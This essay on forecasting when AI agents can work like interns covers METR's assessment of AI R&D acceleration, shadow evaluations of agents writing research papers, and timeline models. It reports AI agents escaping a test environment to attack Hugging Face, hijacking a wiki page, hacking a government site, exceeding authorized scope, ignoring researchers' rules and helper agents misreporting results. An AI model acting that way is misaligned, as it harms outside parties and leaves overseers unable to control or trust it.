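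The current policy instead sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which depends on the speed of the research and not on whether a model can fill a particular job. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, according to a comment Zvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious. It considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed an early warning threshold, and agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

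Changing the threshold makes Anthropic's results harder to compare with forecasts of an intern-level agent. METR spent about 11 weeks examining the company and found that its researchers used models mainly as assistants, with people in control. A company could pass the new threshold by using models as assistants, even if it had no agent that would have passed the old one.

The public also has to take much of METR's work on trust. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check but argued that publishing the details would show other companies how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a reasonable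 safety argument, but it also served the interests of a company that was about to sell shares. METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates" how much development was speeding up, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

#### What it means for Claude to "lead"

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Naam points out that in the company's chart, Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90% of research tasks but completes none of them autonomously.

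The index comes closer to the old threshold than a productivity poll does, because it describes who does what. A good intern may well lead a small project under supervision. However, Claude could lead 26% of the work without replacing any researcher, for example by leading about a quarter of each one's tasks. A drop-in worker would take over all the tasks in one job. Also, a model assigned the ratings, so the rise from 1% to 26% is only as reliable as that model's interpretation of "leading".

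Anthropic also compared Claude's judgement with people's in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*. The best model's choice of next step in research sessions beat the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, gentic.news reports. Claude's success rate on the hardest open-ended tasks reached 76% in May, a rise of 50 percentage points. A language model judged those tasks too, and the Center for AI Safety's automated judge passed more than twice as many freelance projects as people did, so it is hard to know how many of Claude's successes a researcher would have accepted.

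### Two unpublished research questions

Researchers outside the companies have tried to test AI research without relying on an automatic score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of a paper that was not yet public, so the agent couldn't look up the answer or remember it from training. The researchers who wrote that paper, who had spent months on the same question, then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

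The researchers used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike its usual data. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days (including a one-day extension), $3,000 to spend on calls to the model, separate credit for chips to run experiments, and full access to a computer and the web.

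Twelve of the project's collaborators made predictions beforehand. Nearly all who answered the question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, which proved too pessimistic. The agents searched the literature, repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The only technical problem they couldn't solve was a bug in OpenClaw, the program that ran them. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses sensible and similar to their own early ideas, and a few minor results interesting.

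But they rejected both papers without hesitation. The agents had tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, given up on them too early, and drawn conclusions that the evidence didn't support. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours and settled on a method after five. The other considered six approaches and abandoned all of them within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then concluded that the kind of detector it wanted could not exist, which Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called "a huge leap".

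| | Personas | Table data | Table data, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and program | Claude Opus 4.8, OpenClaw | Claude Opus 4.8, OpenClaw | GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex |
| Use of the $3,000 | Just over a third in six days | About 40% in six days | All of it in just over two days |
| References (original paper's) | 16 (52) | 36 (69) | Not stated |
| Original authors' score, out of 6 | 2 ("Reject") | 1 ("Strong Reject") | Not stated |

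The third run tested whether OpenClaw had held the agents back. GPT-5.6 Sol found a real set of changing data to work with, which was an improvement. But it spent most of its money trying out ideas, had only a few hundred dollars left for writing, and made no new contribution either.

These results come from two questions and a handful of runs. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approach. Some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of human control, which they disclose as a possible bias. Six days is much less time than the original authors had, although both Opus 4.8 agents stopped with most of their money unspent. The researchers couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited that model's abilities in AI research.

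The rejections also don't contradict OpenAI's claim. OpenAI restricts its research intern to well-defined tasks, while Kirgis and colleagues deliberately chose open-ended ones. Few human interns could write an acceptable NeurIPS paper in six days. A fairer task for an intern would be to rerun a published paper's code and confirm its results. According to Anthropic's essay, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time on a test of this kind in 2024 and achieved nearly the highest possible score fifteen months later.

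Some of the agents' other failures are more relevant, because they would annoy anyone who supervises an intern. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit. The agents acknowledged the researchers' rules for how long to spend exploring, then ignored them. The researchers also paid for one review from the best reviewing tool available, but only one of the two agents used it. One agent stored an access key among its files, where others could have found it. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that instructions got lost when the software condensed the agents' context windows, the same problem that made Patel's coding agent undo his optimisations.

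The agents did at least report negative results instead of inventing positive ones. Helper agents misreported results five times, but the lead agent, which had been told to double-check them, caught it every time.

### Direction

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) argues in *Automating AI Research* that much AI research breaks down into tasks that take a person a few hours, such as cleaning data or launching experiments. He points out that such tasks now fall within the time horizons of the best agents. That fits the evidence from both companies fairly well. But somebody still has to decide which tasks are worth doing, notice when results make no sense, and stop the agent from doing things nobody asked for.

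#### Choosing and judging

At OpenAI, people still do most of the high-level planning. It made up a minimal share of the agents' output in August, even though all the other kinds of work had grown over eight months. METR reached a similar conclusion about Anthropic. In McCandlish's summary, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself, though METR also saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

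In the shadow evaluations, agents began with good ideas but responded poorly when results went against them. David Africa, one of the reviewers, observed that an agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". Anthropic's comparison of next steps tests a smaller decision. A model that usually picks the better next step can still fail to notice that the whole project should start again, because each small repair looks sensible when the model compares it only with other repairs.

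The agents were similarly weak at judging results. They could send drafts to AI reviewers, which rejected most of them and found many of the same flaws as the human experts. But the reviewers listed fatal flaws alongside trivial ones, and the agents gave both about equal weight and responded to serious criticism by adding caveats. When one lenient reviewing tool recommended acceptance, both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports, although the stricter reviews were much more accurate.

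This suggests that developers could use a dependable AI reviewer to train better AI researchers by reinforcement learning. Kirgis and colleagues mention this possibility, but they can't tell how good the reviewers were, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would also have been right about them.

For now, people do most of the judging, and it takes up a growing share of their time. Human review became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A research lead can check one intern's work in about an hour a day. If she has ten agents that each produce as much as an intern, checking their work fills her day and leaves no time to decide what they should do next.

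#### Asking when unsure

A good intern saves some of that time by asking before she makes a mistake. OpenAI's count of interventions doesn't separate cases where the agent stopped to ask from cases where a researcher happened to notice a mistake. The difference matters to a supervisor, who can leave an agent alone if it reliably asks for help but otherwise has to check on it regularly, even when nothing is wrong.

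The amount of agent time makes this more important. Suppose a researcher's agents run for 24.8 hours in total during her working day, and each needs her attention once every two hours. If the agents ask, she gets about 12 questions, which take her two hours at ten minutes each. If they don't ask, she has to look in on all of them more often than that, because she doesn't know when a mistake will happen. (The intervals are invented; OpenAI publishes only the agent time.)

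In the shadow evaluations, the reviewing tools disagreed about a paper, and asking a question would have helped. A human intern would probably have asked her supervisor which tool to believe. Kirgis and colleagues wanted to see what the agents could do without a supervisor, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agents would have asked one.

#### Staying within the assignment

An intern also has to know what she isn't allowed to do. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Fortune (2026) reported that days before OpenAI announced its research intern, evidence emerged that another group of its agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had not disclosed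 it.

OpenAI and Anthropic have been investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models "took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic", according to Axios, as quoted in *Is This the Singularity?*. The incidents include a hack of an Australian government website, but "problematic" is a broad word, and most may have been minor. The total also reflects how much more work agents do than interns. If agents and human interns both seriously overstepped once in 5,000 assignments, a company with 20 interns each doing one assignment a day would see about one such incident a year, while a company giving its agents 20,000 assignments a day would see about four a day.

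OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. It shelved the release in September because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to a Reuters story on a Wall Street Journal report. A more capable agent may be harder to keep to its assignment, since it can find more ways around an obstacle, including some that its supervisor never thought to forbid.

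A company can give such an agent fewer permissions, but this also limits the work it can do. In August OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra to more secure research environments after early signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement-learning work OpenAI analysed fell by 59%. Other models received about 85% of the computing power Astra-class models lost, so most of the work continued with weaker models. Even if an estimate correctly predicts when agents will be able to do an intern's work, a company may still not use its best agent for that work.

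## Why the same gaps yield different dates

Suppose AI agents need only one more thing to work like interns, a method for learning on the job, and that finding it will take six years of research at the 2026 pace. If research starts at the beginning of 2026 and the pace never changes, researchers find the method in 2032. If the pace doubles at the start of 2028, the remaining four years' worth of research takes two, and they find it in 2030. If the pace quadruples in 2028 instead, they find it in 2029. If the pace stays the same until 2030 and then halves, the last two years' worth takes four, and they find it in 2034.

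More generally, the method arrives at the time *T* for which

∫ *r*(*t*) d*t* = *W*, integrating from today to *T*.

*W* is the work left, measured in years at today's pace, and *r*(*t*) is the speed of research at time *t* relative to today's. Forecasters who compare lists of missing abilities are comparing their estimates of *W*. They can agree on *W* and still give dates many years apart if they disagree about *r*(*t*).

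### AI that speeds up AI research

In June 2025, Kokotajlo and Patel agreed that AI agents couldn't learn on the job as people do, but Patel's median date for solving the problem was 2032 and Kokotajlo's was the end of 2028. Kokotajlo expected a superhuman coder in early 2028. Research on better algorithms would then speed up, and speed up again once AI could do all of AI research, so an innovation that otherwise seemed likely in 2032 would arrive by the end of 2028.

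This requires a large speed-up. Suppose the superhuman coder arrives in March 2028 and research at its normal pace would produce the method in mid-2032. Researchers and their AI systems then have ten months to do about 4.3 years' worth of work, so they must work about five times as fast as normal.

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic gives a first measurement to compare with that. Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR thought the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, Infobae reports. Anthropic's own index of test scores showed a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. Applying that share to the index's 1.9 suggests that AI use alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 ×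 0.9).

The effect on Kokotajlo's date depends on how the speed-up changes from here, and one year of measurements is compatible with all three of the following scenarios. If the speed-up stays at 1.9, the 4.3 years' worth of work takes 2.3 years and the method arrives in mid-2030. If it grows by another 0.9 every year, the method arrives in spring 2029. If it doubles every year, it reaches 5 by March 2028 and the method arrives that November, about when Kokotajlo expects it.

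Even a constant speed-up takes two years off Patel's date if it also applies to the search for a new way of learning, which is doubtful. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. It also thought growth from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. But progress could accelerate further as AI takes over more of the research.

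It is also unclear whether progress has sped up for good or only jumped once. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi thinks the unreleased models that METR included rule out a single jump. He points out that someone could argue from Anthropic's public models alone that progress jumped with Mythos and otherwise continued as before. A method that was six years away would arrive in five years if one year brought two years of progress and the old pace then returned. It would arrive in three years if the new pace continued.

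The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial one, according to Zvi. Zvi wasn't surprised, and wrote that a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away.

*On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026) reports that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave about a one-in-three chance that AI companies will build superintelligence, meaning systems far better than people at almost everything, within a year if they don't slow down. He had changed his mind mainly because of METR's findings and what AI systems had recently done in mathematics and computer science research. In his scenario, AI could make ten years of progress in one, about five times the speed-up METR measured. A superintelligent system would easily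 do an intern's work, so his forecast implies at least a one-in-three chance of an intern-level agent by November 2027 if companies don't slow down.

#### What could hold the speed-up back

AI companies don't consist mainly of software engineers, as Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, points out. If AI made programming instant and free, the rest of the research would soon set the pace. Suppose AI does a share *f* of the work *s* times as fast and doesn't affect the rest. The overall speed-up is then

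1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f* ÷ *s*).

If programming is half of the work, speeding it up can at most double the overall pace. Kokotajlo's date requires a fivefold speed-up, so AI has to take over at least 80% of the work. At exactly 80%, it would have to do its part almost instantly. A superhuman coder isn't enough unless coding makes up nearly all of AI research, so Kokotajlo's forecast depends heavily on the next step, when AI also chooses and interprets the experiments. In 2026 people still did most of that at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

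Research also gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. A company whose AI writes 95% of its code may need all that help just to keep its old pace. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, left this effect out of the original forecast behind *AI 2027*. Including it pushed their dates back by one to two years, according to Wiblin.

OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028, almost exactly when Kokotajlo expected the superhuman coder. The Indian Express quotes the company as saying it is "making strong progress" towards it. But managers may set ambitious goals on purpose, so a company's goal is not a median forecast. Less encouragingly, Naam found that OpenAI's agents weren't finishing longer tasks without help by July 2026. This can be true even if test scores are improving twice as fast as before, because doing well on tests is different from working unaided, which an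 intern's manager would care about more.

People could also slow research down deliberately. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. If research doubled in speed from 2028 but stopped for all of 2029, the method in the opening example would arrive in 2031 instead of 2030. Christiano's forecast includes an explicit condition about deliberate slowdowns, but most of the others don't.

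### When computing power stops growing so fast

Companies have increased the computing used for training more than fourfold a year, partly by taking chips, electricity and engineers from the rest of the economy. Wiblin expects this to get much harder between 2028 and 2032, because by then AI would already be using a large fraction of all three. He also thinks the next step might be a single model that costs $1 trillion or even $10 trillion to train, and investors may refuse to pay for it unless AI is clearly replacing human labour on a large scale.

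Such sums are plausible if the computing used in the largest training run grows fourfold a year. Suppose that a run costs $5 billion now and that computing gets 30% cheaper every year (both figures are invented). The cost of the largest run then grows 2.8-fold a year and reaches about $860 billion after five years.

This is why Patel expects the yearly chance of a breakthrough to be lower after 2030, a view he sums up as "this decade or bust". He thinks progress will then have to come mostly from better algorithms, and that researchers will have used up the easy algorithmic improvements too.

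A drop in the yearly chance can delay a forecaster's median by years. Suppose the chance of finding the missing method is 12% in each year from 2026 to 2030 and 3% a year after that. The total reaches 50% in autumn 2032. If the yearly chance through 2030 is 10% instead, the total is only 41% when growth slows, and it doesn't reach 50% until mid-2036. With a constant 10% a year, it would reach 50% in mid-2032. Two forecasters who differ by only two percentage points on the yearly chance before the slowdown can therefore have medians almost four years apart. Because a median soon after 2030 is so sensitive to small changes in the yearly chance, the forecaster's probability by 2030 is more informative.

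#### Thinking time and reinforcement learning

Ord argues that two important sources of recent progress will be hard to extend. OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, improved partly because they had much longer to think about each question. According to Wiblin, who relies on Ord's analysis, thinking time accounted for more than two-thirds of the gain. Going from no thinking time to a minute per question was feasible, but the world doesn't have enough chips to give models 10 or 100 minutes for ordinary questions.

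The other source was reinforcement learning. Ord estimates that it may use computing only a millionth as efficiently as learning to predict the next word did. In his December 2025 essay, Patel quotes Ord's conclusion that companies would need to increase the computing they use for reinforcement learning about a millionfold to get an improvement like that from one GPT generation to the next. At fourfold growth a year, that increase would take ten years.

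In January 2026 Wiblin gave these limits as a reason why progress might be slower in 2026 than in 2025, but Anthropic's models improved faster. He had said in the same episode that he wasn't confident in the argument, because AI companies have repeatedly found something new to scale up when an old method stopped producing gains. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which is evidence against the idea that computing power alone determines how fast AI improves. But computing power was still growing throughout the period METR examined, so its findings are weak evidence about what will happen when that growth slows.

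The supply of computing also affects what an agent costs to employ. Wiblin reported that some agents cost hundreds of dollars an hour, about as much as a human software engineer. Hiring an intern is much cheaper than using Claude Opus 4.8, which cost about $350 per finished workflow on OSWorld 2.0. Prices for a given ability usually fall quickly, but an employer could reasonably wait a year or two before using an agent, even after one can do the work.

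Even within the AI Futures Project, forecasters disagree about how much a shortage of computing would matter. Scott Alexander, a blogger who has followed these forecasts closely, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* that he mostly adopts the group's dates but prefers Eli Lifland's later ones to Kokotajlo's. One reason is that Kokotajlo's dates seem to depend on a long argument, which Alexander couldn't entirely follow, that a shortage of computing won't slow the search for better algorithms. Alexander expects a worldwide shortage in about 2028, when Kokotajlo's dates require research to speed up. Research on algorithms consists largely of experiments that run on chips, so if the shortage comes then, an AI company could have millions of AI researchers but too few chips for their experiments.

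### If agents need a new approach

Some critics think researchers are improving the wrong kind of system. Yann LeCun, who built a digit-reading neural network in 1989, thinks the first AGIs may use deep learning but won't be language models. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, expects the first AGIs to combine insights from deep learning with something else. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes both positions, assumes for the sake of argument that the critics are right, and asks how much that would delay AGI.

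He uses a rule of thumb called Lindy's Law, by which something that has lasted *a* years can be expected to last about *a* more. It fits the formula

*P*(a new advance within *t* years) = *t* ÷ (*a* + *t*).

The transformer came out in 2017, nine years before his essay, so the formula gives a 50% chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, so the chance of an advance that important is 50% within 16 years and 25% within about five. By his reasoning, someone who thinks AGI needs an advance on either scale should still give a 25% chance that the advance comes in the next three to five years.

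The table adds a smaller advance, chain-of-thought reasoning, and extends all the rows to 75%, counting from mid-2026.

| An advance as important as | *a* | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought reasoning (2024) | 2 years | Early 2027 | 2028 | 2032 |
| The transformer (2017) | 9 years | 2029 | 2035 | 2053 |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 2031 | 2042 | 2074 |

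Alexander is right that needing a new paradigm doesn't make the danger remote. But the same rule gives a one-in-four chance that nothing as important as the transformer appears before 2053, so it supports long timelines almost as well as short ones. The table also shows that the date depends heavily on the size of the missing advance. The rule's date matches Kokotajlo's if learning on the job needs an advance the size of chain-of-thought reasoning, and Karpathy's, about 2035, if it needs one the size of the transformer.

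Alexander thinks progress will be faster than the rule implies. More people work on AI than ever, and AI will increasingly help them. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but companies spent most of that time building up computing power, which they could now use for a new method almost immediately. He also expects companies to ignore new paradigms as long as language models keep improving. If the improvement stops, he thinks they would spend a few confused months trying existing proposals, then continue at the old pace.

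Those few months are the weakest part of his case, because he assumes that somebody has already proposed the right method. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement* argued that people expect AGI soon only because language models have been so successful, so anyone who thinks language models will fall short has no compelling reason to expect a much better paradigm within five or ten years. The commenter added that neuroscientists have studied the brain for a long time without finding one.

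AI may also be less help with this kind of research. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* argues that current AI is very good at making predictions within an existing framework but isn't designed to replace the framework with a simpler one. Its example is James Clerk Maxwell, who reduced a patchwork of laws about electricity and magnetism to four equations. The equations implied invisible waves that nobody had detected, which later became the basis for radio. A system trained on all the measurements of Maxwell's time might have predicted experimental results perfectly without leading anyone to radio.

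Ord makes a similar distinction in his interview with Wiblin. If AI progress mostly requires small changes found by trial and error, current models may be able to find them, and progress could become explosive. If it requires rare ideas, such as building intelligence from networks of simple units, AI has not yet shown that it can produce them. Ord was impressed that an AI had disproved a famous conjecture by Paul Erdős, because it connected two areas of mathematics that nobody had known were related. But he said mathematicians also have to create new theories and decide which questions are interesting, and he saw no sign of AI doing that.

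A speed-up like the one METR measured might bring better note-taking, cheaper training and longer context windows sooner, but do little for a method that depends on a new idea. Applying the full speed-up to *W* therefore makes sense for people who think the gaps need only steady engineering, but not for LeCun's supporters, who think they need new ideas.

LeCun's objection is also weaker against intern-level agents than against AGI. An agent with good notes may be enough for a summer placement, so firms could use language models to do most of what their interns do now even if LeCun is right that these models won't become AGI.

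### One gap after another

In November 2023, Erdil's median estimate for replacing fully remote jobs was 40 years, or about 2063. He later appeared with Tamay Besiroglu on Patel's podcast, in an episode called *AGI is still 30 years away*. If the title is accurate, his estimate moved to the mid-2050s. But Patel's titles are only a rough guide, since he also used the word AGI in the title of Karpathy's interview, where the ten-year estimate was for AI that could work like an intern.

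A forecast of several decades can come from one extremely difficult gap, or from several moderately difficult ones if researchers can only work on one at a time. Karpathy's ten years matched four gaps being worked on at the same time, each with even odds of closing within about 3.8 years. The table compares that with the same four gaps when work on each begins only after the previous one closes. It also adds two gaps that nobody has noticed yet. The figures are invented, as before.

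| Gaps | Even odds that all have closed, if they close side by side | Even odds that all have closed, if they close in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 10 years | 20 years |
| Six | 12 years | 31 years |

Two people could therefore agree on all six gaps, and on how hard each one is, and still disagree by almost two decades.

There is some evidence for both arrangements. Wiblin reports that when companies trained models to reason about mathematics and code, the skill mostly didn't carry over to other tasks, as many people had hoped it would. The models got much better at mathematics but still couldn't book a flight or organise a successful event. A senior employee of an AI company told Wiblin that this had lengthened his own timelines, because it ruled out one route to very fast progress. Agents did become more independent around the end of 2025, which Wiblin attributed to Anthropic training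 them specifically for that.

Companies now pay doctors and scientists to write questions and worked examples for AI models. Patel quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who saw a resemblance to the expert systems of earlier decades, for which companies paid experts to write down rules. Millidge moved slightly towards longer timelines because models that need so much help seem to lack the core of learning that an AGI must have.

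But if each ability needs its own training, a large company can assign a team to each one. The known gaps, such as computer use and asking questions at the right time, therefore seem likely to close mostly in parallel. In 2026, computer use improved quickly while coding was also improving. Gaps that people discover only after closing others have to be closed one after another. Patel expects more of these. He says AI researchers have already solved general understanding, learning from a few examples, and reasoning, each of which once seemed sufficient for AGI. He predicts that by 2030 they will also have made significant progress on continual learning, and that he will then be pointing to something else that is missing.

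This is a good argument about the target in Patel's essay, AI that can completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. It is less convincing for an intern, whose job is small enough for a manager to describe fairly completely. Still, some unknown gaps will probably appear when agents actually do the job. By July 2026, experimenters had put AI managers in charge of a café and a shop, where they dealt with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Wiblin considered such odd experiments the best available attempts to measure the gap between clean and messy work, and listed the nature of that gap as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting.

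### From able to employed

A forecast about employment also needs an assumption about how long firms take to use an agent that can already do the work. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander estimates capability and adoption separately. He gives a 25% chance that AI will be intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He then gives a 25% chance that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs less than three years after that point, and a 50% chance that it will take less than ten.

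Adding the medians gives roughly 2044 (medians don't add exactly, but this is close enough to show the scale). Alexander's dates for when AI will be able to do office work and when it will be doing most of it should therefore be about ten years apart.

He based the ten years on personal computers, which took about 20 years to spread after they became invaluable for most jobs, and on signs that AI was spreading faster. A firm that bought computers also needed technicians, security experts and special software, whereas a capable enough AI could install itself and train the staff. His main reason to expect a longer delay is regulation, though he notes that even Waymo's regulatory delay was only about five years.

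The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who describe AI as a "normal technology", think adoption will be slow because organisations have to change how they work, and better models can't do that for them. Alexander gives some probability to dates after 2045, partly out of respect for their view.

Patel calls the slow-adoption explanation "cope", an excuse for models that can't yet do the work. Following the researcher Steven Byrnes, he asks how skilled, experienced and enterprising immigrants manage to join an economy immediately. He thinks a humanlike AI would fit in even faster, because it could read a company's entire message history in minutes and learn at once what the firm's other AI workers already knew. Hiring a person is risky because a firm can't easily tell who is good, but it could copy an AI it had already tested.

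Patel and Narayanan could both be right, but about different agents. Patel's argument is persuasive for the worker he has in mind, but it doesn't apply to an agent that needs a file of corrections and regular checks. Such an agent could be good enough to replace some interns and still spread slowly, because each firm would have to write the corrections, arrange the checks and decide what the agent may access or change. Intern-level agents may therefore face a longer delay than the more capable ones that follow them.

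Ord adds a delay that would apply even to a superintelligence produced by self-improvement inside a data centre. He told Wiblin that it would resemble a brilliant graduate applying for a first job. It would be the best candidate in any field and would advance faster than a person, but it wouldn't know the company's culture or have earned anybody's trust, and it would never have lived through a recession or a public row over its own decisions. He guessed that it could take another six months to 20 years to reach senior-level work, depending on the job. Many copies could pool their experience, but they would still have to wait for events to happen.

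Ord's delay hardly affects an intern-level agent, because he thinks such a system would start with entry-level work. His median of 2038 is for "transformative AI", which he defines as capable of taking over the world and of making science and technology advance twice as fast. That date is much too late to use as his estimate for useful office agents.

#### What the revenue suggests

Patel proposes a financial test of whether AI can replace knowledge workers. They earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so firms would pay trillions for AI that could do their jobs. In December 2025 he put AI companies' revenue four orders of magnitude below those wages. By July 2026, according to Todd, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was running at $100 billion a year. If "tens of trillions" means $10–50 trillion, that revenue was 0.2–1% of wages, a gap of two to three orders of magnitude.

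Patel had expected the models to earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, but they may get there several years early. Wiblin reports that at one point in 2026 Anthropic's revenue was growing at an annualised 8,400%. That pace couldn't last, because revenue would have exceeded the world economy by 2028. By November, Patel's interview with Christiano included a section on why revenue growth was slowing even though METR had found that progress had doubled.

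Revenue is a rough measure of adoption and an even rougher one of replacement. It includes payments from programmers who use an agent and keep their jobs, and from firms that try an agent and drop it after three months. The figures show that adoption can be fast where agents work well, which in 2026 mostly meant coding. They are weaker evidence about firms where an intern's work consists of following up with colleagues and reading old email.

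### The main estimates

Few forecasters rank their own assumptions, so the last column is an interpretation in most rows.

| Forecaster | Date made | Target | Predicted date | Assumption that moves it most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil | November 2023 | AI that can replace 99% of fully remote jobs | About 2063 | Whether growth in computing power largely determines progress |
| Cotra | November 2023 | The same | About 2036 | Growth in computing power drives progress |
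| Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | Drop-in remote worker | 2027 | Computing power and methods keep improving at the recent pace |
| Patel | June 2025 | A small business's taxes, from start to finish | 2028 | Computer use improves slightly faster than language models did |
| Patel | June 2025 | Learning any white-collar job as well as a person | 2032 | Automated research gives no large speed-up |
| Kokotajlo | June 2025 | The same | End of 2028 | Automated research speeds up progress about fivefold in 2028 |
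| Karpathy | October 2025 | An agent one would hire as an intern | About 2035 | The next decade brings about as much change as the last |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a goal) | Agents learn to choose and judge research as well as carry it out |
| Patel | December 2025 | Human-level continual learning | 2030–2035 | Progress comes gradually, without one decisive breakthrough |
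| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Spring 2026 | 80% success on software tasks of eight hours or more | 2030 | Growth in time horizons slows sharply |
| Alexander | 2026 | AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 | How much AI speeds up its own development |
| Ord | July 2026 | Transformative AI | 2038 | Self-improvement doesn't cause an explosion |
| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence | One-in-three chance by November 2027 | Companies don't slow down, and research keeps accelerating |
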